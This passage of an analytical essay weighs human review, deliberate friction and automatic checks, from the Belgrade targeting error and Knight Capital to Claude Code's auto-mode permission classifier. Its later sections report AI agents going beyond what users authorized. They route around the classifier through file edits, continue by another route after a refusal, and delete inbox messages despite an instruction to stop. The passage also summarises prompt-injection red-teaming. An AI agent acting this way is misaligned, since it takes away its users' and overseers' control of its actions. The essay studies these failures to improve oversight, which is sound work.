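The CIA's only target nomination of the war was a Yugoslav military supply directorate. The agency's analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they worked out a location from three outdated maps and arrived at a building 440 metres from the directorate. The Chinese embassy had recently moved there. The US State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities did not show it. Several reviews then passed the target because each relied on the one before. Lindsay calls this circular reporting, in which more and more supporting documents repeat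 a single mistake.

Extra reviewers add much protection only if they fail independently, as with the separate program versions that Butler and Finelli studied. If three reviewers look up the building in the same outdated database, the second and third reviews add almost no protection.

Belgrade is a difficult case for Baker's argument because an analyst did have doubts, and telephoned headquarters about them on the night of the strike. When asked about the danger to civilians, the analyst could not name a specific concern, and the bombing went ahead. A pause does little for someone who lacks the facts to make a case or the authority to stop the process. The 2019 analyst in the Minab case had the facts, but recorded them where the people choosing targets would not see them.

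The case is not purely an example of a slow process, however, because NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, had demanded 2,000 targets, which made weak ones easy to justify. It shows that people can rush decisions without modern software, and that a chain of human reviews can give false assurance. It does not show that extra time is useless to a reviewer who can consult an independent source.

### Checks that take no time

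A simple program could have caught the Minab error without delaying anyone. It would check the date on each target record against the three-to-five-year rule and hold back any overdue record. It could also look up each set of coordinates in public maps and business listings, and search other intelligence systems for notes about the site. A computer can run these checks on a thousand targets in the few minutes Maven took to prepare the list. Palantir has since added similar functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

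This is a serious objection to Baker, because speeding up the process did not require less checking. Its designers could have made it both faster and safer by adding a date check along with the faster screen. Baker could reply that the right check is easy to specify once everybody knows what went wrong. An automatic check looks for the errors its designers foresaw, but a person browsing a map may notice others.

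A date check also creates work for people. The former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst said that the United States had fully developed only a small fraction of its potential targets in Iran, and that staff updated even those more slowly than the rules required. If so, the program might have held back much of the list. If it had held back 400 of the first thousand targets, and each took an analyst one hour to clear, 20 analysts would have needed 20 hours. Centcom would then have had to postpone those strikes, drop them or waive the check.

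## Does deliberate friction improve decisions?

Holding back each of 400 target records for an hour is deliberate friction. People add friction for several purposes, and a given measure may serve only some of them.

| Purpose | Everyday example | In the welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| Make a person think first | A student writes down an answer before turning to the back of the textbook | The caseworker reads the file and records a view before the fraud score appears |
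| Buy time for new information | A house buyer waits for the survey before signing | Ten days pass between the letter and the suspension, so the claimant can send payslips |
| Bring in an independent second judge | A patient sees another doctor before agreeing to surgery | A colleague assesses the file without knowing what the first caseworker decided |
| Make a harmful act harder | A medicine bottle has a child-resistant cap | A manager who wants to suspend 50 claimants at once must type in the number of households |

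A 30-second pause before a score appears does not supply missing evidence, such as a payslip. *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* (La Rosa and Beretta, 2025) describes other ways to design AI advice, including systems that give no answer when a case is too hard and systems that argue for opposite options so that the person has to choose. It adds that most experiments have paired one person with one system under controlled conditions, and that data from real applications are lacking.

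### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is friction that makes people think for themselves at the moment of decision. Doctors used it before they had AI advice, for instance by making themselves rule out one alternative diagnosis. The idea rests on a theory that people make most decisions by quick shortcuts and seldom switch to slow analysis. Similar prompts seem to work elsewhere. In *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2022) mentions research in which people spread less misinformation after someone asked them to consider whether a headline was accurate.

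Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early test of deliberate friction with AI advice. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it failed to recognise the key ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

In two designs, participants immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation, and one also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Three others used cognitive forcing, requiring participants to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI was supposedly processing the image. The sixth design had no AI.

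| Design | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion with explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people without any AI still did far better. Over all the meals, forcing made no real difference. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the overall averages imply that participants found the right ingredient in roughly 72% of the other meals without forcing and 67% with it. That gap may be chance. If it is real, forcing raised *d*, the share of errors that people correct, but also made them reject more good advice, which may explain why it made no real difference overall. Forcing would then help only where the system is wrong fairly often.

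The three forcing designs did about equally well, so a 30-second wait may help as much as requiring participants to give their own answer first. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses designs by user ratings would tend to choose less effective ones.

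Buçinca and colleagues also compared the benefits for participants with high and low "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who got the whole task right, including the best substitute, from 2% to 11%. The rise among low scorers, from 3% to 6%, could be chance. Both groups gained by similar amounts on the easier task of finding the ingredient, so the benefits were less unequal than the whole-task results suggest. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less. The tasks concerned meals, and participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about experts treating patients.

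### Heart sounds and a failing system

In a later study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians to each classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with AI advice. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction.

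Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The others followed a simple form of cognitive forcing, in which they listened, gave their own answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. Accuracy fell because wrong advice drew people away from right answers. The sounds had not become harder, since the initial answers of participants who judged before seeing the advice stayed about as accurate throughout.

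Judging first did not help. The two groups scored about the same overall, and in the last block those who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. That gap amounts to little more than one heart sound per person. Scores varied so widely that, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the true gap could be anywhere from 27 points in favor of seeing the AI's answer first to 2 points in favor of judging first. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from making people judge first in this setting, and weak evidence that it does harm.

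Six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported the decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. The set-up makes this explanation plausible. The system was wrong about every sound in the last block, and because there were only two possible answers, it contradicted these participants whenever they were right and agreed with them whenever they were wrong.

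A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, check vital signs or order another test, whereas the participants in this experiment had only a recording and a few details such as age group and sex. Nearly half had no professional experience. Reliability fell quickly and in the same order for everyone. The mismatched pictures began when the advice became wrong every time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A real malfunction might be subtler, and a tired doctor might find it harder to spot.

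A hospital that recorded doctors' first answers and tracked how often they disagreed with the system could notice the malfunction even if no individual doctor did. The experiment did not use the first answers this way. Suppose doctors alone are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They will then disagree with the system on 30% of sounds if it is 90% accurate, on 50% if it is 50% accurate, and on 75% if it is always wrong.

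Other experiments also find that having a first answer only partly protects people from wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time (plausible range 51% to 78%). When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched 64% of the time. They could therefore tell good advice from bad, but only to some extent.

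The order in which people receive an AI's opinion may matter less than the designers of cognitive forcing hoped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians received the AI's opinion either first or second, and both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources.

### Showing which advice to doubt

The trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had a better result. Among its 72 physicians, those who saw the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the three models' average confidence in a recommendation was below ChatGPT's general accuracy on medical test questions, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three models were 100% confident.

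This result is compatible with the heart-sound experiment because the two studies tested different remedies. Judging first takes the same extra effort on every case and doesn't show where the system has failed. The traffic light varied from case to case, so physicians could save their effort for the red ones. They could also check the advice against each patient's history, examination findings and laboratory results. The planned session of about 75 minutes for six cases allowed roughly 12 minutes for each.

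The two experiments also used accuracy figures differently. Participants in the heart-sound study read that the system was 96% accurate, which probably made them trust it too much. In the nudge trial, an accuracy figure appeared above each recommendation to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes. Since physicians saw the figure and the light together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

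The signal may work less well in practice. The researchers planted the errors in the advice, so the models that rated it were checking for mistakes they had not made. According to the registration, one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the same model that gave the advice. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may well be confident about it, and models trained on similar text may share the mistake, in which case a green light would make matters worse.

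### Waiting for new facts

A waiting period can help even if nobody thinks any harder, as long as new facts arrive and someone acts on them. Suppose the welfare agency sends 400 letters, and 100 of the flags are wrong. Sixty of the wrongly flagged claimants reply within ten days. Caseworkers read 80% of those replies in time and accept 75% of the ones they read. The wait then prevents 36 wrong suspensions, but the other 64 wrongly flagged claimants still lose their payments. The 300 people whom the software flagged correctly each draw ten more days of benefit, a total of 3,000 days.

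Doubling the wait would double that cost, and it would help only the claimants who reply late and those whose letters sat unread. Phoning the 40 who never answered might help more people. To choose sensibly, the agency needs to count how many people reply, how many replies someone reads in time, and how many of those change the decision.

### British-led shifts in 2003

Field evidence for slower decisions comes from the 2003 air war over Iraq. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe studied time-sensitive targeting, which covers strikes on targets that appear too late for the usual 24-to-72-hour planning cycle. British officers led some shifts in the coalition's air operations centre. They reviewed the risks and benefits again before approving a strike, while American leaders pressed ahead. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and caused no significant unintended harm to civilians or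 their property. Fyfe credited the British officers with "a very positive dampening effect" on the pace. Baker, who argues that useful checking happens during delays, retells these findings in Artificial Bureaucracy.

The shifts differed in more than pace, and targets were not assigned to them at random. The British worked under tighter rules of engagement, so they may have refused risky targets that an American leader was free to approve. Those refusals would have prevented harm regardless of pace.

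Other safeguards also applied. Stutz (2003) reported during the war, in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*, that the targeting team estimated the danger to civilians before a strike could happen. The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) wrote that Britain approved every operation that used British forces or bases, and sometimes influenced American plans. British caution may have made some American-led strikes safer, which would shrink the visible difference between the shifts. The ministry had also given its commanders in the region authority to attack such targets quickly, so the British system was not designed to be slow.

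Fyfe was a senior duty officer in the same centre, according to Barnes & Noble's description of the study. He could therefore observe the work closely, but he was judging his colleagues. Baker gives no number of strikes for either kind of shift, and without one, the absence of incidents is weak evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 strikes without an incident would still be compatible with a rate of one incident per ten strikes.

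A count of accidents also leaves out the targets that escaped. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain*, the US Air Force wanted faster strikes because its opponents had learned to expose their vehicles and weapons only briefly. If a missile launcher gets away during a careful review and later kills people, the delay has contributed to those deaths. Fyfe's comparison gives some support for putting a cautious person with real authority in charge, but less for delay itself, since that person might have made the same refusals quickly.

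### When a second reviewer adds anything

Two reviewers are independent if the errors that one misses are no harder for the other to catch than any other errors. If the first catches a share *d*₁ of the errors and the second a share *d*₂, the share that both miss is then

(1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂)

If two people each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 16% of errors. But if each misses 40% because those errors leave no trace in the file, both will miss the same 40%, even if they work in different buildings and never speak, so independent people also need independent information.

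The rule for combining reviewers' views matters as much. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, and each reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions and overturns 2% of the right ones.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions left | Right decisions overturned | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer | 80 | 196 | 276 |
| Two independent reviewers, either can overturn | 32 | 388 | 420 |
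| Two independent reviewers, both must agree to overturn | 128 | 4 | 132 |
| Second reviewer copies the first | 80 | 196 | 276 |

A second reviewer can therefore make things much worse or much better. Letting either person overturn a decision catches the most errors, but it more than doubles the total number of errors because it also overturns many right decisions. Requiring both to agree before overturning a decision nearly eliminates that damage. Letting either person act is better if leaving a wrong decision in place does more than about four times the harm of overturning a right one. An air strike surely meets that condition, so either reviewer should be able to stop it, but a routine loan may not meet it. The EU's rule that two people must confirm some biometric matches also lets either person prevent action, because both must agree before anyone acts on a match.

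A second judge who sees the first answer is seldom independent, as with the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions and the chain of reviews before the Belgrade bombing. Software can also be swayed by a first answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used simulated clinicians who gave language models either expert or deliberately misleading reasoning, and the models' recommendations shifted toward whichever they received. A doctor who types in her own diagnosis and asks for a second opinion may therefore get her own diagnosis back. *AI Consilium* warns of the opposite risk, that a plausible second opinion may talk a physician out of a correct decision.

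An organisation can measure how independent two reviewers are by planting errors in a set of cases, giving the same cases to each reviewer separately, and counting the errors that both miss. If each misses 40% and both miss about 16%, they are close to independent. If both miss 35%, the second reviewer adds very little. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second makes them more independent, as does giving the second a different source, such as the employer's payroll instead of the tax record. Somebody else should settle disagreements, because people who settle their own disagreement with a system often give way.

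### The price of friction

Even a 30-second pause on each of 400 fraud flags takes three hours and 20 minutes of the 14 hours that two caseworkers have in a day. Making a proper first judgment on every flag takes far longer, because the caseworker has to assess the whole file. Extra mental work can also worsen other decisions. *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) found that emergency physicians admitted 28% more patients when their mental load was in its highest tenth than when it was in its lowest, for the same kind of patient. The study measured load in general, so it does not show that a forcing step would have this effect, but a step that prevents one patient's misdiagnosis may leave the physician with less attention for the next patient.

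People also find ways around friction. A caseworker who must record a view before the score appears can enter "no fraud" every time and correct it afterwards. The agency could detect this if someone checked for first answers that take only two seconds. La Rosa and Beretta warn that excessive friction causes frustration and habituation, and that forcing steps may be counterproductive where time is critical. Measures that make a harmful act harder also lose their effect with repetition. A manager will probably think about the number of households when typing it in once a year, but not when doing so every morning. Software agents that keep asking for permission also train people to respond without thinking.

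On present evidence, friction is best used to direct people's effort to particular doubtful cases that they have the means to check. One randomised trial, which used planted errors and a warning light that added little time, supports this. A general pause can reduce blind acceptance of bad advice, but it did not help people whose system was failing and who had no other source of information. For errors that a missing document would expose, a waiting period makes more sense than harder thinking, as long as the harm from waiting is small and somebody reads the incoming post. For rare and irreversible acts, an independent second judge with the power to stop them is worth a second salary. Buçinca and colleagues proposed saving the strongest forcing for the small share of decisions where it is likely to change the outcome, which would also give people fewer chances to get used to it.

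## Can automatic checks do the approver's work?

If people save their attention for a few doubtful cases, software has to check the rest. People decide in advance what an automatic check will stop, and the check then acts on every decision while the system runs. A hard limit blocks anything above a fixed number. A pre-action rule allows or forbids a type of action, such as deleting files. An automatic halt stops a whole process when a measurement passes a set threshold. A learned classifier is a model that evaluates each action in context. At the welfare agency, a hard limit could stop the software from suspending more than 50 claimants in a day, however high those claimants scored.

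Stock markets depend heavily on such checks, because trading software can do enormous damage before anyone has finished reading a screen.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

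The fault lay in a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to track when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the eighth server started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept trading after filling the customers' orders.

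Over 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders became 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others.

Staff had chances to intervene. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The position would have passed that limit within a second if it grew at an even pace, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, gave no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was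 working, which started Power Peg on those too.

A person with a working stop button could have limited the loss, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. The SEC also found that the firm had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it, which would have shown millions going out for 212 coming in. Knight had no firm-wide limit that blocked orders automatically, and no rule requiring a second technician to check an installation. It knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it had one for some strategies of one trading group.

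Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after a drill. The firm fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders. In 2013, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the market access rule.

### Pre-trade limits and market-wide halts

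The SEC had adopted that rule in 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to have checks that reject a bad order before it reaches an exchange. One check rejects any order that would take the customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital threshold. Another rejects orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct control of the financial checks and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

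Someone still has to choose the thresholds. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists findings that some firms set unreasonable capital thresholds, some exempted certain order types from their price checks, and some relied on a vendor's controls without understanding them. Knight had a similar gap. Its cap on order prices did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders arrived before then.

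A halt covers cases where each order looks acceptable but the whole market is falling fast. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide for US investors, explains that trading on all US exchanges stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. Neither threshold causes a halt after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. A separate mechanism forbids trades in a single share outside a price band around its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

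Market-wide trading halts are a form of deliberate friction: they give people time to find out whether a fall is a panic or justified, but do not make that distinction themselves. Critics fear that traders who see a halt coming will rush to sell first. Trading halted four times in March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more and trading costs rose just after the markets reopened, but that purchases of the hardest-hit shares recovered. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by a trade body for exchanges, found that selling pressure eased after halts and that traders held back beforehand instead of rushing. The trade body has an interest in that finding, and four halts in one month are little evidence.

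### What each check does when it is unsure

| Check | What it compares | What happens in a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | A number with a threshold | Nothing special: an error below the threshold passes, and a sound decision above it fails |
| Pre-action rule | A type of action with a list | Whatever the author chose: allow, ask a person or refuse |
| Automatic halt | A measurement of the whole process with a threshold | Everything stops, harmless activity included, while people look |
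| Learned classifier | An action and its context with instructions or examples | Its builders choose whether it allows, blocks or asks |

Referring doubtful cases to a person helps only if the software can tell which cases are doubtful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built software that sorts an agent's tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something, so that a user can forbid a whole category. In a simulation of such bans, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. When it referred low-confidence cases to a person, the share of forbidden tools that could run without review fell only to 11%, because most of its mistakes were confident ones, and needless interruptions rose to 7%. A rule against deleting files therefore gives a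 firm guarantee only if the system enforcing it can reliably recognise a deletion.

### Approval fatigue

Ordinary users of software agents now face the same problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running most commands or changing files. A long task can produce dozens or hundreds of these requests, and many users stop reading them, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

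Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Like the Durham officers' agreement with their risk tool, this is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, since most requests are probably harmless. Users' settings are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have either turned them off at some time or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

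User review can also fail for reasons other than tiredness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the approval covers whatever code is inside the script. Even an alert user cannot make an informed choice after seeing only the script's name.

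### How the classifier works

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second language model reviews actions in the user's place. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan in the terminal and in one popular code editor.

The software applies the user's rules first, with a few exceptions. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad action. The classifier also does not read the files and web pages the agent has opened, which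 may contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

The check has two stages. The first is fast and gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower second stage, which reasons about them. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full check wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the full check also missed more of the dangerous actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, while the first stage alone missed 6.6%. With only 52 cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

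These figures give *d* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.004 in the arithmetic of review. Such a checker reduces the number of errors as long as more than about one action in 200 is dangerous. It is probably worthwhile well below that rate too, since an agent that is blocked needlessly usually only has to try again.

If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code does not run the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. If an unattended run has no user to ask, the blocked action still does not run and the agent carries on with other work.

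### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic compared the classifier with people before changing the default. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text differed, so approving it did no harm. The classifier judged the same commands.

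People blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
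| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That compares with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for the person alone.

The table also shows that people's misses overlapped with the classifier's more than chance would predict. People blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If the two sets of misses had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of those 116, not 6. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

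People also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick clickers from the start. Fatigue cannot be the main reason people's overall rate was low, because they let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

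### How far the result carries

The experiment is good evidence that people who click through a coding agent's requests are a poor safeguard, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers. None of the testers' own code was at risk, and they had no experience with the project that might have helped them spot an unusual command. But they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a developer with a deadline. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

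The choice of commands matters more, because each was clearly dangerous from its text, which suits a model that reads every word of every request. Real mistakes often depend on what the user meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what she meant, but the classifier has to infer it, so the experiment largely left out the cases in which a person has an advantage.

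A test that plants only dangerous commands also measures only *d*, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The evidence that the classifier seldom blocks harmless work comes from the separate sample of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic also studied real use in May and June 2026. It used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

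This comparison does not rely on the artificial workspace, but users chose their own mode. They may have kept manual approval for their most delicate work. If so, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if approval helped. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious harm occurs in 6 of every 10,000 sessions in either mode, and that out of every 10,000 sessions the safety systems flag 95 manual ones and 250 automatic ones. The rates among flagged sessions would then be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests this happened, but a rate for all sessions would rule it out.

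Anthropic's data also show that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible and makes plan review a promising place to focus their attention. But users often reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% does not measure how many dangers they caught.

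Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, since an agent that does not wait for approval can work for longer. Even so, it advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice makes sense if the reviewer sees only a few requests and knows the system well, even though people caught 13.6% of the dangers in the test. The experiment did not test reviewers under those conditions, so the advice rests on judgment. Users who follow it can still keep the classifier by staying in auto mode and writing a rule that sends chosen commands to a person.

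### Cases the builders had not seen

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode, run in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Each task made the user's aim clear, but not how far the agent was allowed to go. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

There were two reasons. First, of the 253 actions in the test that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode lets through. Agents often used such edits to get the same effect as a command that the classifier would have examined. Second, of the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier blocked 29.7% of those it should have blocked and 31.9% of those it should have allowed, so on these tasks it did not distinguish between the two.

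Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of task, and see no contradiction. Anthropic had warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. It has changed the classifier since April, so the 81% is not a current miss rate. But the result shows that a checker can do well on one set of cases and fail on another that its users would consider similar.

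Adversarial testing is a deliberate search for such failures. In a two-week project, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and reported the successful ones to Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

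Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions could make agents harm their users. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. By the 3/*n* rule, 720 independent attempts would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario are far from independent, so the 72 scenarios support only a bound of about 4%. Auto mode also can't account for much of the result, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models with the permission checks off.

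Some dangers do not appear in the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command that the user had requested. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. The researchers' own checker ran each command in an isolated copy of the system, gave the approving model a short report of what had changed, and blocked both. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report.

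### The work left to people

Somebody has to choose the rules, and users seem reluctant to commit themselves. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

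| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model refers doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules set 81% of them to "ask", which postponed the decision until the action came up. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that the rules sent back to them. The gap between this group and the people who decided every action is statistically reliable, but Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Several of the unrequested actions were also mild. For example, nearly everyone allowed the assistant to phone the airport, which many users might welcome.

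Rules are still worth writing where the answer is always the same. If a user tells Claude Code in conversation not to publish anything, the classifier will treat this as a reason to block publishing. But the software may drop that message when it shortens the record of a long session, whereas a written "never" rule stays in force. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, then watched it delete messages from her real inbox and ignore her instruction to stop.

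People also have to handle what the checker blocks, and their decisions can undo much of a good detector's value. In Yan's second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved 46% of them. Anyone who installs a classifier should therefore measure what happens after a referral as well as how many dangers the classifier detects.

How an action is displayed may affect whether approvers block it. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, including the amount, data or recipient, and blocked a far larger share than the testers in Anthropic's study, who saw raw commands. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but another experiment also suggests that the display matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examines sequences in which every step is allowed but the last one completes something the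 user has forbidden. Reviewers who saw what the pending step would cause made fewer unsafe approvals and decided faster than reviewers who saw the same evidence as a log. The sample was small, and the difference in unsafe approvals remains uncertain.

A refusal does not always stop an agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Auto mode instructs a blocked agent to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. When auto mode returns control to a person after three blocks in a row, that person needs to see all three attempts, because the latest request may look harmless on its own.

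## Where should limited human attention go?

Two caseworkers who spend 20 minutes on each fraud flag can together review 42 a day. If the welfare agency's software makes thousands of decisions a day, most will take effect without human review, so someone has to choose which ones the caseworkers see. There are four common ways to choose, and each leaves different errors unseen.

| Where people look | What they can find | What they miss |
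|---|---|---|
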